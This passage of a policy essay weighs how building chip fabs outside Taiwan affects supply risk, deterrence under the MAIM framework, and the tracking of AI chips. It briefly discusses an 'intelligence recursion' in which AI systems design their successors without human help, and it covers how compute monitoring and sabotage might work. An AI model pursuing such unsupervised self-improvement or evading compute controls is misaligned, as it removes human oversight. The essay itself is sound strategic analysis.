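The US–Taiwan trade deal of January 2026 has the same aim. Taiwanese companies promised $250 billion of direct investment in the United States. The US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) describes a second $250 billion as further investment, but the Stimson Center describes it as credit that Taiwan's government will provide to those companies. If it is credit, it may finance part of the first $250 billion, so adding the two sums could count some money twice. The department also presents TSMC's latest $100 billion as a result of the deal, so it may also be partly included in these sums.

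In return, the US set its general tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15 percent and offered chipmakers a duty-free quota linked to what they build. While a company is building an American fab, it may import 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity without paying the chip tariff, and 1.5 times once the fab is finished. A company building a fab for 10,000 wafers a month could import 25,000 wafers' worth of chips a month duty-free during construction and 15,000 afterwards. The quota rewards companies for building in America while letting them keep most of their production in Taiwan.

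Some of these terms remain unsettled. In June, Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, wanted the quota agreed before any broad chip tariff and said of the tariff, "the later the better," according to 中央社's *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026). The Supreme Court had struck down the tariffs behind the general rate, and the administration turned to Section 301, a law against unfair trade practices. In July it put a 10 percent duty on some Taiwanese goods. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026) reported that Cheng said the rate was not final. A second investigation, into whether 16 trading partners have too much manufacturing capacity, was still open in late November. Taiwan's government said it was confident about the outcome, according to 應's *美援引301條款牽動台美關稅* (2026).

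US export controls can also lead companies to cancel chip plants in the United States. According to Lee, Solidigm, an SK Hynix subsidiary that makes storage chips rather than AI processors, scrapped two plants in New York, an investment of about $45 billion, after struggling to get US approval to ship equipment to its factory in China.

### Can anyone copy Taiwan's chip industry?

The main practical objection is that Taiwan has much more than fabs. More than 300 companies there design chips, make the masks that carry circuit patterns, run fabs, and package and test the results, often close to one another. The Stimson Center considers this hard to reproduce because the processes are complex, the equipment is specialized and the work needs a steady supply of skilled people. Taiwan's government said in February 2026 that moving 40 percent of its chip capacity to the US was "impossible." (That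 would be a bigger job than the American goal of meeting 40 percent of US demand.)

TSMC's record in Arizona so far partly supports the objection. The company took more than four years to get from announcing its first American fab to running it at volume, even though it was copying its own process with its own engineers. CNAS estimates that a new fab takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer. Customers had booked all of the fourth Arizona fab's capacity before construction began. But the first fab now matches Taiwan's yields and makes a profit, so the difficulty seems to be speed and scale rather than making advanced chips in America at all.

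A country can also benefit from having only part of the cluster. In the hypothetical war, even modest Western production delayed China's catching up by about a year. A small domestic share could therefore be quite valuable, and the policy starts to bring benefits before it reaches the 40 percent goal.

That reply assumes that someone can package the chips. If Taiwan were cut off tomorrow, wafers from Arizona would pile up until Intel or a South Korean packaging company adapted its lines to them and Nvidia tested the results, which could take many months. Packaging plants also cost much less than leading fabs. Until the first packaging plants open in Arizona, another billion dollars for packaging would probably add more usable chips in an emergency than another billion for fabs.

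## How moving chip production affects deterrence and chip tracking

Chip plants in Arizona limit what the West would lose if a war cut off Taiwan. They could also make that war more or less likely, and change how easily governments can track AI chips. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend domestic chip plants without discussing either of these effects.

### Taiwan's fabs as a target

The deterrence chapter of "Superintelligence Strategy" lists "AI chip fabrication facilities" among the things that insiders might covertly sabotage, and at the top of its escalation ladder, states threaten "non-AI assets." Taiwan would be an obvious place for such sabotage because it has most of the fabs that make America's AI chips, but the chapter never mentions them. Section 6.2.1 never suggests that China might invade Taiwan to hold back American AI, and the paper doesn't discuss a blockade as a maiming attack.

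Six months after "Superintelligence Strategy," Hendrycks and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025). They argued that advanced AI chips depend on such delicate supply chains that a powerful country could choke them off "for months or years," which they gave as one more reason to think sabotage would work. They didn't name Taiwan, but it is the best example.

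The following is inference. If cutting off a rival's chips counts as sabotage, a blockade of Taiwan could be a maiming attack, and domestic fabs would make the United States less vulnerable to it. That fits poorly with MAIM, which needs each side's AI projects to stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues want formal understandings that states will not fortify their datacenters, and a chip supply that China cannot blockade is a mild form of fortification.

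Moving chip production would have only a mild effect on deterrence because a blockade of Taiwan is a poor way to stop an urgent threat. The project most likely to alarm Beijing is what "Superintelligence Strategy" calls an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems design their successors without human help. It would run on chips already in American datacenters. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, and a blockade would do little to stop one that took only months. A blockade would also hurt carmakers, phone companies and China's own chip buyers, whereas "Superintelligence Strategy" says attacks should be confined to the dangerous project. China could still attack datacenters and power plants wherever the fabs were.

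Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research organization RAND, names chip foundries as possible targets of preventive attack in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He warns that a state cannot "maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure." But he thinks many ways of making an AI industry more resilient pose little threat to anyone, and he counts spare capacity among allies as a form of resilience. A fab in Arizona seems to be one of these low-threat measures, since China has no reason to fear the building itself.

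### China's motive to cut off the chips

The "silicon shield" is the idea that Taiwan's chip industry protects the island because China and the United States both need its chips, so China would hesitate to attack and the United States would defend Taiwan.

Taiwan's chip production may be starting to invite a Chinese attack instead of deterring one, according to Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) in the Lawfare article *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*. US export controls have cut China off from many of the best chips made in Taiwan, so China has less to lose if production stops. The American lead in AI depends on those chips. If Chinese leaders decided that the US was about to pull permanently ahead, stopping production would slow the Americans and give China time to catch up. Domino Theory's *The Feedback Loop Driving the Taiwan Crisis* traces the link between export controls,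 AI and the threat to Taiwan to late 2022, when Washington announced sweeping controls on October 7 and OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months later.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect politics, above all the Communist Party's commitment to unification, to remain the main influence on Beijing, and they don't predict a war over chips. They also give reasons for Beijing to be cautious, including a fragile economy, doubts about whether the Chinese military is ready, and the possibility that Chinese leaders regard talk of imminent human-level AI as hype. Mueller adds that China might be content to let American companies pioneer the technology, follow closely behind, and then put it to better use. With that plan, China would want to spy on American labs, and attacking them could be counterproductive.

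An attack on Taiwan could also still cut China's own supply of AI chips. Nvidia supplied about a third of the AI chips shipped into China in the first half of 2026, and those chips come from Taiwan. This deterrent is getting weaker as Huawei grows.

One proposal for strengthening the shield is to threaten to destroy TSMC if China invades. "Broken Nest," a 2021 paper in the US Army War College's journal, argued that the US and Taiwan should make this threat, according to Asia Business Daily's *'TSMC Chotohwa Strategy' Growing Geopolitical Risks Amid US-China Conflict*. Elbridge Colby repeatedly endorsed the idea on social media before becoming the Pentagon's policy chief in 2025. The threat deters China if it wants the fabs or depends on their chips, but not if it wants to deprive the US of chips, because destroying the fabs would do that.

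Factories outside Taiwan weaken this motive. Suppose American companies have 100 units of computing power and expect to add 200 over the next year, about the rate at which the world's stock grew in 2025. If every new chip comes from Taiwan and China cuts the supply, the companies end the year with 100 units instead of 300, a loss of two-thirds. If the US makes and packages 40 percent of its new chips at home, which is the Trump administration's goal, they end with 180 units, a loss of 40 percent. China would gain less from a cutoff, though still a lot.

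The difficulty is that moving production takes years. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe a "shrinking window of opportunity," because a chip cutoff would hurt the US most before TSMC's overseas plants can work independently of Taiwan, which they don't expect before 2030. A Chinese government that planned a cutoff would have a reason to act before then. The same years include a Chinese party congress in late 2027 and presidential elections in both Taiwan and the US in 2028.

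The argument is sound, but the window may close too slowly to create much urgency. Taiwan's economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, expects the island to still make 70 to 80 percent of the world's chips in 2035. Waiting also helps China, because each year Huawei replaces more of the Taiwanese-made chips that Chinese companies would lose in a war. The window matters most if Beijing believes superintelligence is only a year or two away, but then a blockade might come too late to stop it.

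### Whether the US would still defend Taiwan

Moving production could also weaken the second part of the shield. A Wall Street Journal op-ed, published in extract by CNAS (2026), calls Taiwan "the factory floor for U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence" and warns against letting China control it. If that is why Americans would fight for Taiwan, each new fab in Arizona slightly weakens their reason to do so.

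Some Taiwanese fear this. Tseng Hsien-ying, a Taipei city councillor and former TSMC engineer, said in October that Taiwan was losing capital, talent, technology and orders, and that this could weaken the silicon shield within two to five years. His warning and Kung's forecast both appear in 程 (2026), *嫌台湾太远，美军方砸钱推芯片回流*, an article in China's state-run Global Times that draws on Taiwanese media. The newspaper has an interest in making Taiwan look abandoned. But Trump had given the Taiwanese reason to worry by telling rallies that the US would soon have half of the world's chip capacity. Kung said he didn't know how Trump had calculated that figure.

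America's dependence on Taiwan's chips has not secured the island a firm American commitment. The Taipei Times reported that in 2026, when Taiwan still supplied nearly all of America's AI chips, Trump suggested that delivery of a major arms package could depend on how relations with China were going. The Lowy Institute's *Chips made Taiwan indispensable AI can make it unstoppable* warns that Washington can use Taiwan's dominance as leverage against it, by demanding concessions or raising tariffs. The 2026 tariff negotiations confirmed this.

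Defense Priorities, which favors a more restrained US foreign policy, doubts both parts of the shield. It argues that China might accept enormous economic costs if it thought it was losing its chance of unification, and that a war between great powers would harm the US far more than losing the chips. It recommends easing tensions with Beijing, partly to allow time to diversify the chip supply. Domestic fabs would reduce the American stake in Taiwan, which is a benefit to people who think the US should stay out of a war over the island but a serious drawback to those who think the prospect of American intervention keeps the peace. Section 6.2.1 does not address this disagreement, and it proposes a way to cope with an invasion but no way to prevent one.

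Taiwan's government replies that new factories can tie the two countries more closely together. Lin Chia-lung, the foreign minister, argued in Foreign Affairs in November that the US needs Taiwan to win the AI competition with China, and called Taiwan an "indispensable" partner, not a competitor. In its response, the State Department welcomed TSMC's latest $100 billion for Arizona as evidence of "increasingly close" ties, according to Voice of America's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026). Lin's separate op-ed, *Why Taiwan Is Critical to the U.S.–China AI Competition*, described AI as an industrial system that runs from electricity through chips and servers to applications. Taiwan has firms in several of those layers, so it could remain indispensable even if it lost some chip production.

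The record so far mostly supports Lin, though he is arguing his country's case. TSMC's American plants still use Taiwanese packaging and research, and its newest processes start in Taiwan. David Feith, a former White House official, also called Taiwan's role in AI irreplaceable for the foreseeable future, as Fan reported in *Taiwan’s global AI role pivotal, US analyst says* (2026). Feith was more worried about underinvestment in asymmetric defense, meaning relatively cheap weapons that can inflict heavy losses on an invading force. Taiwan has begun to treat those weapons as part of its technological appeal. Campbell (2026), in *How Taiwan Is Turning Tech Supremacy Into a Security Shield*, describes its bet on drone swarms as well as chips. Drones would help deter an invasion wherever TSMC builds its fabs.

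### What the dispute over MAIM means for Taiwan

Most critics of MAIM don't discuss Taiwan's chips, but some of their objections bear on where fabs should be.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) responded to "Superintelligence Strategy" for RAND within days of its release, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr later summarized their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writing that the threat to sabotage a rival's AI projects isn't credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. If he is right, Taiwan becomes a more attractive target, because an attacker unable to hit that many sites in America could still slow American AI by stopping chip production in Taiwan, which is a single island near the Chinese coast.

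Fabs in Arizona take that option away but move the target onto American soil. China would risk much more by attacking Phoenix than by blockading Taiwan, which should make an attack less likely, but more dangerous if it happened. Hendrycks and colleagues want datacenters far from cities so that maiming attacks don't endanger civilians, yet TSMC is building its American fabs in Phoenix, one of the country's largest cities.

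Mazarr proposes an alternative to MAIM in which the US and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each makes its own more resilient by hiding, dispersing and duplicating parts of them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Domestic chip production fits these strategies better than it fits MAIM.

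Another objection concerns red lines, the points at which a state would start sabotage. David Abecassis raises it in *Refining MAIM* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of superintelligence. He argues that a red line at fully automated AI research comes too late, and that companies approach it in steps so small that no single one would justify an attack. He suggests deterring rivals at an earlier and more visible stage, such as advanced chip fabrication. Fabs would then be the main thing to monitor, and each new producing country would add sites to inspect. Monitoring would still be manageable because advanced fabs are enormous and all depend on one Dutch company for their most important machines.

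In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and datacenters are unreliable signs of progress toward superintelligence, since a better algorithm can matter as much. In his example, the US sees China stockpiling high-end chips for a national cloud service, mistakes this for a race to superintelligence and orders sabotage. New American fabs could mislead China in a similar way. A country would build them if it feared losing Taiwan, but also if it planned to keep racing toward superintelligence during a war, and China might find it hard to tell which reason applied.

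Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also argue that deterrence can work without precise red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that limit is. States could start with a rough line, such as an intelligence recursion, and clarify it through talks. This answer is reasonable for training runs but less useful for chip supply, because fabs take years to build and also serve ordinary customers, and because Hendrycks and Khoja don't say how large a lead in chips China should treat as a threat.

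Oscar Delaney, who had criticized MAIM with Peter Wildeford, later put numbers on it. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the argument into three claims:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the US alone develops superintelligence (70 percent).
2. If so, China will take maiming actions that delay American AI by at least six months (60 percent).
3. If both hold, the US will back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

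Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 percent, which Delaney describes as the chance that threats or attacks slow AI development by six months or more. But his second claim already includes a six-month delay, so by his figures the chance of such a delay is at least 42 percent (0.7 × 0.6). The 25 percent is the chance that this delay happens and the US also backs down. All three probabilities are one analyst's judgment, so the result is best treated as a rough guide.

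Delaney says that if fighting had already started over Taiwan, attacks on AI infrastructure on US soil would "seem less outlandish." Mueller also thinks either country might attack the other's AI industry in such a war. Raising Delaney's second figure to 80 percent would raise the product to about 34 percent if the third figure stayed the same. But the third figure would probably change too, because a country already at war has less reason to back down to avoid one.

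Losing Taiwan's chips might slow American AI by six months, even without an attack on the US. Delaney's list of maiming actions, which runs from cyberattacks to nuclear detonations, does not include this. Domestic fabs would reduce that risk, an argument "Superintelligence Strategy" could have made for its Taiwan proposal.

### Tracking chips from more factories

The nonproliferation pillar depends on governments knowing where high-end AI chips are. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the chips come from "complex and centralized supply chains" and that few companies can make them. Under their licensing plan, a seller would tell the government which chips it was selling and to whom, and trusted companies could skip the license if they reported every resale or move. Concentrated production makes this tracking practical because officials would only have to check the records of a few large sellers.

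Hendrycks and colleagues want AI chips treated like enriched uranium, but in section 6.2.1 they also hold up the Oak Ridge enrichment plant as a model and urge nations to build the chip-making equivalent at home. Governments that worry about nuclear weapons track uranium, but they also try to limit how many countries can enrich it. If many nations followed the advice to build at home, more governments would have chip production to supervise, and smugglers could look for the one with the weakest controls. Neither Hendrycks and colleagues nor their main critics work through this problem, so we can only infer how serious it would be.

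The problem is small for the United States alone. Nvidia sells the same processor whether TSMC makes it in Taiwan or Phoenix, so a new fab doesn't add a new seller. American inspectors can also visit a plant in Arizona without asking a foreign government. Dispersion would matter more if countries also built up their own chip designers, each selling under its home country's export laws. Allies could reduce the problem by agreeing on common licensing rules, perhaps through Pax Silica, which had grown to 25 signatories by November 2026.

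More packaging plants would also complicate the paper's plan for security hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest adding tamper-evident seals and motion sensors at the end of manufacturing. Today TSMC could do much of that work in Taiwan. With plants in several countries, regulators would have to check that each one installed the same devices.

Concentrated production has not prevented smuggling so far. Nearly all of the chips that Epoch AI estimates had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025 were made in Taiwan. The chips are diverted after they are sold. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a facility in Singapore that buys chips under a valid license and reroutes them to China. More inspectors at datacenters would probably reduce smuggling more than keeping fabs in one place.

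Terrorists and small rogue states, the main targets of these controls, cannot build an advanced fab. They would have to buy or steal chips, or rent access to them. China's growing output gives them another possible source that American licenses don't cover. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that Beijing will track its own chips out of self-interest, but a war over Taiwan would make such cooperation much harder.

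### A large lead and a balance between rivals

Hendrycks and colleagues want domestic fabs to protect the West's advantage in AI chips, but that goal is hard to reconcile with their account of deterrence. The appendix to "Superintelligence Strategy" describes the purpose of competitiveness as improving "relative power over other states," while the deterrence chapter says superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities." By Epoch AI's count, the US has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022. If chips will do the work of employees, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, China already has a large disadvantage.

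"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that countries should compete in making chips instead of trying to be the only one with capable AI. Datacenters that serve ordinary customers would be acceptable, and inspections would distinguish them from projects to build superintelligence. But the same chips can be used for either purpose. The paper illustrates an intelligence recursion with 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, and a company with a very large stock of chips could switch many of them from serving customers to running those copies. China could tolerate a wide American lead only if it trusted inspections to catch the switch in time.

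So far China has had less reason for alarm than one would expect from the chip figures, because its best models are only months behind. If that gap widened, the pillars of deterrence and competitiveness would conflict. Deterrence would benefit if SMIC and Huawei made enough chips to keep Beijing from feeling desperate, but their success is one of the dangers to competitiveness that American fabs are meant to guard against. Hendrycks and colleagues never say how large a lead would be safe.
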